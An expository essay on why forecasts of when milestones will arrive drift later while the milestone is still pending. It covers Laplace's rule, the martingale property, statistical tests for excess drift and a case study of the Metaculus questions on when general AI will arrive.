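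The oldest version of this reasoning is Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black balls, where every share is equally likely at first and each ball is put back before the next draw. After n draws that all came up white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the chances of further white draws shows that the run has an even chance of lasting about n more. If each white draw stands for a year without the milestone, the result is a heavy-tailed forecast whose median moves two years later per year. Ord shows that the mean of this distribution is infinite. The effect also persists if the underlying hazard rises as a power of time, but it eventually fades if forecasters are sure that the hazard is above some minimum. After a long enough wait, only the lowest hazard remains plausible, and the median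 goes back to moving one year per year.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this approach to artificial general intelligence for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only the annual research effort and that general AI does not exist yet. After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives this person a 1 in 66 chance of general AI in the next year, about a 20% chance by 2036, and a median arrival date of around 2085.

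Davidson rejects that forecast because its starting probabilities are too high. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The report therefore sets the first-trial probability separately, using the records of other ambitious technologies, and prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100. A second input, the number of "virtual successes", determines how quickly failures lower that probability. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/200 with one virtual success and 1/110 with ten.

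That second input also sets the expected drift. With v virtual successes, the median moves later by about 2^(1/v) years for each year without success, which is two years for one virtual success and 1.07 for ten. A forecaster with ten is so confident about the problem's difficulty that they learn almost nothing from failure, and their curve is close to one with a constant hazard.

With one virtual success, a 1956 start and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of general AI by 2036 is 4%. For a central figure of 8%, Davidson also counts trials by growth in research effort and computing power, which puts many more trials in recent years, and gives an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that general AI will never come. Because general AI had not arrived by 2020, weight then shifts toward the versions of the forecast under which that was most likely.

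Davidson's report concludes that failure so far is not strong evidence against general AI by 2036. To put the probability below about 5%, a forecaster needs to have believed before research started that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. According to Epoch AI, the method's main weakness is that it ignores how close existing systems are to the goal. Current forecasts, which use that evidence, are decades earlier. Davidson's numbers are useful here because they isolate the effect of failure so far, and after the first few decades each additional year without success changes the forecast very little.

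### What should stay level on average

A sound forecast obeys a strict condition called the martingale property. Today's threshold probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible threshold probabilities, each weighted by its chance of coming about. If p(t) is the probability at time t that the event happens by some fixed deadline, then

p(t) = E[ p(t + 1) | what is known at t ]

where E stands for the weighted average. The proof is short. The probability p(t) is the average of an outcome that counts as 1 if the event happens by the deadline and 0 if not. Averaging first over everything that could happen after tomorrow, and then over everything that tomorrow could bring, yields the same number as averaging once today. Replacing the 1 or 0 with the date of the event proves the same for the mean date, provided that the curve has one.

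If a thousand unrelated milestones each have a constant hazard of 10% a year, the mean date of each is ten years away. Within the year, 9.5% of them happen rather than 10%, because the hazard applies to fewer pending milestones as the year goes on.

- About 905 milestones are still pending, and the mean date of each has moved one year later.
- About 95 have happened, on average half a year after the forecast and so about 9.5 years before their mean dates.

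The 905 forecasts for pending milestones each moved exactly a year later, or 905 years in total. The forecasts for milestones that have already happened moved earlier by about 905 years in total, so the average change is zero. Anyone who looks only at the pending milestones sees only the moves to later dates.

The median, which is 6.9 years away for the same milestones, lacks this property. Each of the 905 pending medians moves one year later, but the 95 events that happen arrive only about 6.4 years before their medians. That leaves an average drift of 0.29 years per year toward later dates, even though every outcome is counted and every forecaster is right. The size of the drift depends on the skew of the curve. For the evenly spread forecast in the table above, the median and the mean coincide and the average drift is zero. For the heavy-tailed forecast, it is almost a year per year. A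 platform that averages the movement of its median dates across all questions, including resolved ones, could therefore find steady movement toward later dates even if nothing is wrong with its forecasts. This is a good reason for statistical tests of revisions to use threshold probabilities.

Forecast changes that average zero in probability may not average zero in log-odds. Suppose a 20% forecast has a one-third chance of rising to 40% and a two-thirds chance of falling to 10%. The average is still 20%, but the average log-odds fall from −1.39 to −1.60.

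The balance also depends on the forecasters using the correct hazard. If they use 10% a year and the true figure is 5%, about 951 of the thousand milestones are pending after a year and only 49 have happened. Averaged over all thousand, the mean dates move later by about half a year, which is excess drift. Each pending forecast still moves by exactly one year, as it did when the hazard was right, so the error shows up only in the number of milestones that have happened.

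### Can good forecasters predict their next revision?

Forecasters often hear that if they can predict how their opinion will change, they should change it now. Carlsmith, a philosopher, applies this advice to people who become much more worried about AI each time a more capable model appears. If they are good Bayesians (people who revise probabilities by the rules of evidence) and give disaster a low probability today, they should not be able to foresee that the next model will alarm them.

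A reader of the same essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, replied with an example in which an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance each year and comes by 2050 or never. The total chance is about 21% at the start of 2027. It falls a little with each year without a catastrophe, reaching zero at the end of 2050. The most likely next revision is therefore downward, and this is predictable in advance.

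The maxim and the counterexample are compatible because the maxim is about the average revision and the counterexample is about the most likely one. Small falls are common, while the single large rise is rare. A probability cannot drop below zero, which limits how often it can climb. A forecast of 10% has at most a one-in-five chance of reaching 50%, but it may have a 90% chance of falling to zero. So a low forecast is suspect if people can foresee it rising steeply, but not if they can foresee it sinking gently.

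The drift can also go the other way. In the discussion of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, the reader who gave the die example described a company whose shares trade at $100 until a buyer offers $200 each. The price jumps to perhaps $170, then creeps up toward $200 as the closing date approaches, because each day the deal doesn't collapse removes some risk. Shareholders can expect tomorrow's price to be a little higher, but each day they bear a small risk of losing most of the gain.

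Correct revisions can even move a forecast steadily away from the truth. Another case in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay concerns a boat on a river that may have a waterfall ahead. If the chance of a waterfall is 50%, and it is equally likely to be in any of the next ten miles, then after nine quiet miles the chance that there is one at all has dropped to 9%. If the waterfall is in the tenth mile, the crew have reasoned well, yet their estimate has moved further from the truth with each mile. Meanwhile, the chance of a waterfall in the next mile has risen from 5% to 9%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied this combination of a falling overall chance and a rising immediate one in problems such as waiting for a bus that may not come, and describe it as psychologically counterintuitive. In a date forecast, the median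 can likewise move later while the chance of success in the coming year rises.

A platform's list of open questions includes only milestones that have not happened yet. Forecasts on that list should move later on average, because questions leave the list when their milestones happen and their forecasts jump to an early date. Scoring only milestones that have already happened makes the opposite selection. It favors those that came early, and this surprisingly-early bias affects measured calibration.

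Other news can still move the forecast on an individual question in either direction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that its author lowered the near-term probability of fully automated AI research because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that the author had thought quite plausible. The author was responding to missing forerunners as well as the missing milestone, and would have raised the probability had the fast progress come. Averaged over all the news that might arrive while a milestone is pending, a sound threshold probability equals the one given by the old curve after removing the part before today and rescaling the rest. Expected drift is therefore a benchmark for a group of pending questions, and a single question can depart from it for good reasons.

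### Does growing uncertainty push dates later forever?

A different argument reaches the same direction of movement without any passing time. It runs like this:

1. Every forecaster may have overlooked something, and should allow for that.
2. Allowing for error means spreading the probability more widely.
3. The event cannot happen in the past, so the probability can spread only toward later dates.
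4. The median therefore moves later, and will go on doing so for as long as the uncertainty grows.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. It criticizes a 2020 Open Philanthropy forecast with a median of 2050. An invented character called Humbali points out that Yudkowsky's own earlier forecast puts more probability on each year than Open Philanthropy's does. Humbali argues that anyone who admits they might be wrong should move toward the flatter curve, and so toward a later date.

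The third premise is true, but it matters mainly when the forecast median is near. If the median is a year away and the forecaster learns that such estimates are often wrong by ten years, an error that large can only be on the late side. If the median is 30 years away, a ten-year error could go either way.

The argument fails at its second premise, because a curve can widen without moving its median. Suppose the forecast that spreads its probability evenly over 2027 to 2046 keeps its first half, but its second half is stretched from the ten years after 2036 to the hundred years after 2036. The forecast becomes much less certain, and its upper quartile moves from 2042 to 2087, but its median stays at the start of 2037. The median can also move later while the curve narrows, as it does when an evenly spread forecast ages.

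Yudkowsky replies that a very flat curve is not modest. A median 50,000 years away implies about a 99% chance that general AI will not arrive within the next 1,000 years, which Humbali has to agree would be overconfident. A forecaster who loses faith in a model should go back to what seemed likely before the model, which may be earlier or later. The forecast's width already accounts for the chance of error, so there is no reason to widen it again without new information. A forecaster who expects to widen it next year, and so lower every threshold probability, is already violating the martingale property. Yudkowsky does report moving dates for general AI somewhat later, but for a different reason, which is that events have tended to take longer than Yudkowsky's intuitive estimates, a track record that one can check.

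### Always thirty years away

Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the day the forecast is made. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge cited it in a 1993 NASA symposium speech whose abstract predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Open Philanthropy's median forecast in 2020 was again thirty years away. Yudkowsky takes the repetition as a sign that thirty years is what sounds reasonable to forecasters, whatever method they use.

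With a constant hazard of 2.3% a year, the median date is always thirty years away, so even an unbiased forecast moves later while nothing happens. Someone who held that view in 1993 would have named 2023 and given a 54% chance that the milestone would still not have arrived by 2020. If it hadn't, they would then have named 2050. Repeated forecasts of thirty years are therefore weak evidence of bias or of anything else.

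Forecasts of short waits are easier to judge. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* found it suspicious that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had put something like general AI two to three years away and that the wait looked no shorter 20 months later. With a constant hazard and a median of two and a half years, there is a 63% chance of nothing happening in 20 months, so repeating the forecast once is little evidence that it was wrong. But if the forecasts are sound, the probability of so long a wait halves with each median interval that passes without the event. If a crowd gives a median of five years for thirty years and the event still hasn't happened, that probability is 1 in 64. A crowd that kept giving a median of thirty years would look equally bad only after 180 years.

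The probability curve behind a forecast can reveal more than the fact that the forecast keeps being repeated. A forecaster can defend an unchanging thirty years by assuming a constant hazard of 2.3% a year, but must then accept a 21% chance that the milestone arrives within ten years. Vinge also said in his speech that a date before 2005 or after 2030 would be surprising. That implies almost no hazard until 2005, so his median should hardly have moved in the first twelve years, and repeating thirty years would have been excess drift. In the dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy makes a related defence, that the same method applied in earlier years would also have pointed to about 2050. If so, the method gave a fixed date rather than a fixed number of years away, and its match with Platt's law in 2020 was a coincidence.

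A constant hazard also leaves out learning. Under Laplace's rule, decades without success should have lengthened the expected wait, so forecasters who stayed at thirty years must either have seen enough progress to offset the failures or have updated on neither. Since 2020, the forecasts have no longer followed the law. *Broad timelines* cites a graph in which the average wait on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Time passing without success cannot by itself move a sound median earlier, so it does not explain this shift.

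## How to detect movement beyond the expected

The standard for judging a crowd's new forecast is its own earlier one. Take the curve F that a platform published at time t, and suppose that at a later time s the event has not happened. Correcting the old curve in the same way as a stale forecast gives, for each date x after s,

G(x) = (F(x) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Excess drift is the gap between this aged curve and the curve the platform publishes at s. In years, it is the published median date minus the aged median date. In percentage points, it is the published threshold probability for a date x minus G(x). Excess drift toward later dates is therefore positive in years and negative in percentage points.

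### A worked example

Suppose a crowd forecasts at the start of 2027 when the first commercial fusion plant will open, and forecasts it again at the start of 2029, when no plant has opened.

| Chance that a plant opens before… | Published in 2027 | 2027 curve aged to 2029 | Published in 2029 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2031 | 36% | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| 2033 | 50% | 37.5% | 30% | −7.5 points |
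| 2035 | 60% | 50% | 42% | −8 points |
| 2040 | 76% | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| 2045 | 84% | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Median date | start of 2033 | start of 2035 | start of 2037 | +2 years |

For 2035, the aged figure is (60% − 20%) / 80% = 50%, so two quiet years should have moved the median from 2033 to 2035. It moved to 2037, so two years of the four-year slip are expected drift and two are excess. The excess doesn't prove bias, because the crowd may have had bad news about fusion in the meantime. Proving bias requires a gap that tends to go the same way across many questions.

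Stale forecasts complicate the comparison. If nobody had updated their forecast, the platform would still show 2033, and the excess drift would be two years toward earlier dates. That is a fault in the published number, but it is weak evidence about how forecasters reason. To study their reasoning, an analyst should first remove dates that have already passed from the new curve as well, which brings the gap in this case to zero.

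The same calculation works on market prices. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) treats groups of Polymarket contracts with successive deadlines as single curves. The contract for a US strike on Iran by 28 February 2026 fell from 20 cents on 21 February to 7 cents on the 27th, the day before the strike. If a strike was equally likely on each remaining day, given none before, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price to between 3 and 5 cents by the 27th, depending on how the hours are counted. The whole fall was therefore expected drift, though it looked like traders losing confidence, and the price ended slightly above the expected level.

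### Why the gap should average zero

By the martingale property, the old threshold probability F(x) equals the average of the threshold probabilities that the crowd may hold at s. With probability F(s), the event has happened by then and the forecast for x is 100%. With probability 1 − F(s), it is still pending and the forecast has some average value A. So

F(x) = F(s) + (1 − F(s)) × A

and solving for A gives G(x). In the fusion example, 60% = 20% + 80% × 50%. The average gap is therefore zero among pending questions alone, whatever news arrives and whatever the shape of the curve. This is useful because most milestone questions are pending.

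A crowd can pass this test with the wrong hazard, because the error may show up only in how many milestones happen. An analyst therefore also has to add up F(s) over all the questions, including those that have resolved, and compare the total with the number of milestones reached by s.

For medians the rule is only approximate. Suppose an experiment has an even chance of working. If it works, the crowd spreads its probability evenly over the next 10 years, with a median five years away. If it fails, the crowd spreads it over 30 years, with a median 15 years away. The average of the two medians is 10 years, but the aged curve, which averages the two possible curves, reaches 50% after 7.5 years, so even sound forecasters would show an average excess drift of 2.5 years. If the news is milder and the two ranges are 18 and 22 years, the discrepancy is only about five weeks. Medians are good enough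 over short intervals with little news, and threshold probabilities are safer otherwise.

Each interval also needs its own set of pending questions. Suppose that 1,000 questions are open at the end of 2023, and that the aged forecast gives every milestone a 40% chance of happening within three years. News has just raised the chance to 66% on half of them and lowered it to 14% on the other half, so the average gap is zero. If the updated forecasts are calibrated, about 170 of the first half and 430 of the second will still be open at the end of 2026. An analyst who then downloads only the open questions and looks back at the end of 2023 will find an average gap of −11 points, because more of the questions with raised forecasts have dropped out.

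Detecting a modest bias takes many questions. If gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, a test needs about 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 3 points.

### Revisions that predict later revisions

An average gap detects a crowd that consistently moves its dates later. A crowd that reacts slowly to both good and bad news may have an average gap of zero, but its later revisions can be predicted from earlier ones. Suppose news should immediately cut a threshold probability from 50% to 30%, but the crowd moves half the remaining distance each month. The forecast goes from 50% to 40%, 35% and then 32.5%, with each revision half the size of the last.

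Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test for this. A forecast is weakly efficient if its revisions and errors are uncorrelated with its own past revisions. The test fits

r(t) = a + b × r(t − 1) + error

where r(t) is the latest revision. For a sound forecast, a and b are both zero. In the example, b is 0.5. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Forecasters may digest news slowly, dislike contradicting what they said last month, or wait to see what their colleagues do.

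A single event gives few forecast revisions, so *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) considers pooling revisions across events to get a more powerful test. The data in the Bank of England's *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* cover seven inflation outcomes, typically with 23 monthly forecasts of each.

On date questions, the regression should use excess revisions, which are the gaps between each new curve and the aged previous one. Raw revisions would mislead because, among pending questions, forecasts with a high hazard fall every month while those with a low hazard hardly move. Past falls therefore predict future falls even if every forecaster is right.

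*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether, on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a rise in the community prediction one day made a rise the next day more likely. On most questions, a rise made a fall the next day more likely. Only the busiest questions showed momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, meaning a one-point rise predicted a further rise of a tenth of a point the next day. Over two days the effect vanished, and forecasts reversed slightly. The post's author had little confidence that the momentum was real or that it would apply to any particular question.

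The author attributes the reversals to noise. If a stray forecast pushes the community prediction up by a point today and its influence fades tomorrow, the two changes have opposite signs. When the noise is as large as a typical day's real change, the expected correlation between consecutive daily changes is −1/3. Such noise can hide real momentum, which may be why momentum appeared only on busy questions.

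These results provide little evidence about later-date drift. A correlation measures how changes vary around their average, so a forecast that falls by the same amount every day contributes nothing to it. In a regression, this steady fall appears in the constant term, a, which analysts often ignore.

### Movement and uncertainty

A third test for excess movement compares how much a forecast changes with how much its uncertainty falls. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates by the rules of probability, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

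Take a threshold probability that goes 40%, 60%, 35%, 55%, 30%.

- Movement is 0.2² + 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.25² = 0.205.
- Uncertainty falls from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, a reduction of 0.03.

Movement is almost seven times the reduction, which looks like a crowd that keeps overreacting. A single step from 40% to 30% looks like underreaction, with a movement of 0.01 against the same reduction of 0.03. Neither path is suspicious alone, because movement and reduction should be equal only on average. Suppose seven comparable questions stand at 40%. One milestone happens, and the forecasts for the other six fall to 30%. Movement is 0.36 for the first question and 0.06 for the other six together, which adds up to 0.42. The reduction is 0.24 plus 0.18, also 0.42. Leaving out the resolved question would make the totals 0.06 and 0.18, so this test, unlike the average gap, needs the questions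 whose milestones have happened.

For a step from p to p′, movement minus reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). This is positive when a forecast moves toward 50% and negative when it moves away, so the test detects a general pull toward or away from 50%. Later-date drift lowers every threshold probability. It moves forecasts above 50% toward 50%, which counts as too much movement, and forecasts below 50% away from it, which counts as too little. At the median date, the threshold probability is 50% and the step counts as neither. Pooling early and late deadlines can cancel these effects and hide even a strong drift.

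Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with various faults and recorded how often each test detected them. The table gives their results for samples of 100 forecast paths. A useless test would give a positive result about 5% of the time.

| Fault in the simulated forecasters | Movement test | Correlation with the previous change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreact to news | 63% | 14% | 8% |
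| Overreact to news | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Give earlier evidence too little weight | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Give earlier evidence too much weight | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Reason well, but start at 60% instead of 50% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The last row is the closest to a crowd whose dates are all somewhat too early, and only the average change detects it. The average change should therefore be the main test for later-date drift. The movement test is better for explaining why a crowd goes wrong, because it responds to mistakes in how the crowd handles news.

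The movement test can also cover a whole date curve if an analyst divides the calendar into periods, treats the probability of each as a separate forecast, and adds up movement and uncertainty reduction over all of them. The two totals should again be equal on average. The median date alone isn't enough, because dates have no fixed scale from 0 to 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, is likely for a sound forecaster under some set of circumstances.

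### Movement on Metaculus

In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023), Vasco Grilo applied the movement test to 5,335 Metaculus questions, using only the second half of each question's life because Grilo considered early community predictions less reliable. Average movement was 0.0238 and average uncertainty reduction was 0.0191. For the 199 AI questions, the figures were 0.0219 and 0.0144. Grilo also calculated a p-value for each question, which is the chance of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the forecasts are sound. The p-values averaged 0.425 for all questions and 0.413 for AI questions, and Grilo concluded that the data did not reject sound updating.

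Averaging p-values is a very weak test. If every question had a real bias half as large as its own standard error, the average p-value would be about 0.46, which looks harmless. Yet if 199 independent questions were tested together, the bias would be seven standard errors from zero. The p-values themselves are also doubtful. Augenblick and Rabin advise against the usual normal approximation when total movement is below 3, and the average Metaculus question has less than a hundredth of that. The AI questions together have a total movement of about 4.4.

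Grilo's average ratio of movement to reduction is −43, because the reduction on a single question is often close to zero or negative. Augenblick and Rabin instead divide average movement by average reduction. That gives 1.25 for all questions and 1.52 for AI, or 25% and 52% more movement than expected. This excess could come from noise rather than overreaction, because noise adds twice its variance to movement at every step. Grilo's data have about 90 dates per question, or about 45 in the second half. With that many dates, random wobbles of roughly 0.7 points in the community prediction would account for the whole excess over all questions, and wobbles of 0.9 points would account for the excess on AI. In a crowd of 90, the newest forecast holds more than 5% of the weight, so one newcomer can cause a wobble of that size.

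The sample also includes questions with numerical answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for which p(1 − p) doesn't measure uncertainty. Grilo's figures could therefore reflect either sound updating plus noise or moderate overreaction. They provide almost no evidence about later-date drift, which the test is poorly suited to detect.

### Other crowds and markets

Individual forecasters move their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. For noise to explain this, reported probabilities near 50% would have to be off by about 13 points, which is implausible. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half.

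On the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, movement in 286,257 sports events exceeded uncertainty reduction by only 4.6%, or 1.2% excluding tiny trades. Pooling probably cancels much of the excess movement in individual forecasts. But Betfair prices overreacted early in the events and underreacted late, and these errors largely offset each other, so a small overall excess doesn't show that prices are sound at each stage.

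Basketball allows a more direct test because statisticians can estimate the right revision. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, matched minute-by-minute prices on the Kalshi exchange for 1,438 NBA games with records of play, and estimated each team's chance of winning from the state of the game. When that chance rose by one point, the price rose by only about 0.64 points in the same minute, and the shortfall predicted further rises over the next several minutes. The delay was worst when few people were trading. Closing prices before the games were well calibrated, so a market can be right on average and still absorb news too slowly. Milestone questions are more like the thinly traded markets, though a lag of minutes in basketball can't be used to estimate the lag on a fusion question.

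The published measure most similar to excess drift comes from research on insider trading. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) studied Polymarket contracts on events that did happen before their deadlines. It scores each contract by dividing the price change before the event became public by the full change from the opening price to 100 cents. Median scores were negative in every group of contracts, so prices tended to fall before the event. Part of that fall is expected, because a contract loses value as its deadline nears and the event has not yet happened. Nechepurenko therefore subtracted the price predicted by a fitted hazard curve. This moved the median score for formal regulatory decisions since 2024 from −0.21 to −0.02, so expected drift explained nearly all of the fall. For regulatory announcements, the median stayed near −0.8, with an uncertainty range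 of −1.45 to −0.24.

The remaining fall is surprising, since contracts on events that did happen should, if anything, have had good news beforehand. But the evidence is weak, because only 88 of 12,708 candidate markets yielded a score, and only 12 of those scores were robust to small changes in how the event was timed. The hazard curve also came from groups of markets instead of each market's own earlier prices, so a poor fit in one group would look like excess drift.

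*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. For most milestones, a quiet month is weak evidence and a breakthrough is strong evidence. A crowd with this habit would push its dates too late during quiet spells and bring them forward too slowly after a breakthrough.

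*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied markets where people bet on whether someone will achieve a personal goal. Opening prices were if anything too low, but other people's trading pushed them above the true chance of success. Much of the correction came late, from the person whose goal it was. A space agency's landing date is also a goal, so crowd forecasts of it might start too early and slip predictably. Nobody has shown that they do, and agency managers rarely bet on their own deadlines.

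Language models have a related fault. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) regressed each revision on the forecast that preceded it and found that models reasoning about Metaculus and Polymarket questions tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. A crowd that includes many language-model bots could have the same fault.

### How many independent observations there are

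A data set of crowd forecasts usually holds much less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose an analyst has five years of monthly curves for one question and measures excess drift over every 12-month interval. That gives 49 intervals, but neighbouring ones share 11 months, and five years has room for only five that don't overlap. Treating the 49 as independent makes the standard error about three times too small. The analyst should use intervals that don't overlap, or a method that allows for the overlap.

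Forecasts on different questions can also move for the same reason. A single impressive AI model can move 50 AI questions on the same day. If the average correlation between their gaps is 0.3, the 50 questions carry as much information as about three independent ones, and adding more questions with the same correlation would never raise that above 3.3. Fan and colleagues addressed this by sorting their 338 groups of contracts into 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran, and resampling whole storylines to estimate uncertainty. Prices scored 9% better on timing than a constant daily probability did, but the uncertainty range ran from −7% to 26%, even with 12,573 daily observations. A test of excess drift on technology questions should likewise treat all questions about AI, or about one company's rockets, as a single group.

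Sampling a forecast less often reduces the effect of aggregation noise. News accumulates between samples, while noise adds the same amount to each step however long the step is, so monthly curves contain much less noise relative to news than daily ones. Augenblick and Rabin kept only the first Betfair trade in each minute for this reason. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the movement test to language models, instead corrects the result for noise in the reported beliefs. Sampling less often cannot remove lasting changes, such as those caused by a wave of newcomers who stay. An outsider with only the published curve cannot tell these from a change of opinion.

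Finally, each question provides only one observation of drift, however often its predicted date changes. The daily revisions of a threshold probability add up to its last value minus its first, so the average daily revision over five years depends only on those two values. The movement test gets slightly more information from a single path. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a sound forecast has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. A swing of 20 points adds 0.04, so the forecast would need more than 50 such swings before its path alone was suspicious. Low movement on a single path can't show that a forecast is unsound, because a sound forecast can rise to 100% in tiny steps as the days pass without a feared mishap.

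People also tend to examine a question because its date has moved a lot, so its drift is bound to look large. A fair test requires choosing the questions before looking at how their dates have moved.

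## A test case: the two general-AI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus runs two questions on when general AI will arrive. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, and the more demanding *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August of the same year. By July 2026 they had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, respectively. Both medians moved decades earlier after 2020, then later during 2025, and earlier again in the summer of 2026. Most of this movement can be compared with the change that the passage of time alone should have produced.

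### What would count as general AI

The weak question first ran under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and "weakly" came later. It asks for a single software system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test good enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges converse with hidden partners and try to spot the machine;
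- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that turn on what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", so a bundle of specialised programs doesn't qualify. It should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem.

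Each task in the stronger question need only be one that some humans can do. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a Manifold market that copies the criteria, the system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges deliberately ask difficult questions and participants can send text, images and audio files. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the remaining conditions as expertise across many fields, hard tests of intelligence, and robotic skill, such as assembling a model car from instructions. A model that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would not meet these criteria.

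The weak question resolves when someone demonstrates a qualifying system or when its developers credibly state that they have one. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote on it. The question resolves to the date on which the public first learned of the system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later. An open question therefore doesn't prove that the event hasn't happened, since it could still resolve to the date a model was announced last year.

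### Readings since 2020

The table gives medians, with quartiles in brackets where a source shows them. The readings for 2020 to 2023 come from The Decoder. The February 2026 readings for the stronger question come from 80,000 Hours, and the early 2026 median for the weak question comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The rest come from copies of Metaculus's own pages.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
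|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 2024 | 21 October 2027 (December 2025 – March 2032) | 31 July 2032 |
| By February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
| July/August 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 December 2025 – 9 May 2030) | July 2032 (28 November 2027 – December 2041) |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
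| Early 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 2033 (lower quartile 2029) |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (11 November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 – 1 November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

The date on which an archive saved a page can be much later than the forecast on it. A copy of the stronger question saved in October 2025 shows a median of 29 November 2031 and 1,421 forecasters. But the question already had 1,499 forecasters by February 2025 and 1,741 by August, so the copy shows a much older version of the page. Copies saved on 26 July and 26 October 2026 show identical median dates for both questions. A crowd this large is very unlikely to have left both dates unchanged for three months, so the last reading dates from July.

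The Decoder attributed the early fall to advances in language models. The weak question's median moved about eight years earlier between 2020 and 2022, then almost 17 years earlier in the year to spring 2023. The 2023 median, January 2026, has passed with the question still open, which should happen half the time with well-calibrated forecasts.

### How much of the movement waiting explains

In July 2025, the weak question's forecasters gave the event a 25% chance of happening before the end of the year. With so much probability on near dates, the median should move later quickly if nothing happens. Linear interpolation between the quartiles puts about 34% of the probability before mid-June 2026, so the aged median is the date at which the July curve reaches 67%, May 2029. Metaculus's actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. It had moved 14 months later in eleven months, while waiting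 alone would have moved it 24, so the excess drift was about eleven months toward *earlier* dates. The actual median was also earlier than the aged median at the end of October 2025, at October 2027 rather than April 2028.

Straight-line interpolation is only a rough guide because real curves bend. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of waiting time, which bends the curve in the usual way, raises the elapsed share from 34% to 38% but brings the aged median forward only to late April 2029. The size of the gap varies along the curve. The aged curve gives a probability of about 25% by 2 May 2027, compared with about 32% from the June 2026 crowd, but both give between 62% and 63% by 9 May 2030. The June crowd thought the milestone was more likely within the next two or three years than its predecessor did, but not by the end of the decade.

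On this reading, forecasters had received mildly good news about AI, and the later date hid it. But the June 2026 curve has an odd shape. Its lower quartile was five months ahead, and the next 25% of the probability was spread over the following 19 months. By July the lower quartile was two months ahead, and the next 25% was spread over the following eleven. Taken literally, the July curve gives a 25% chance of weakly general AI within two months, and then about a 4% chance in each two-month period after that. Some of that first 25% is probably on dates that have already passed.

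If so, the published median is too early, and even the sign of the excess drift is in doubt. Suppose 12% of the probability in the June 2026 curve fell on dates already past. Removing it moves the median to May 2029, the same as the aged curve's median, so there is no excess drift. At 20%, the corrected median is December 2029, seven months later than the aged curve's. The height of the cumulative curve at the current date would show how much probability to remove, but the listing gives only the quartiles.

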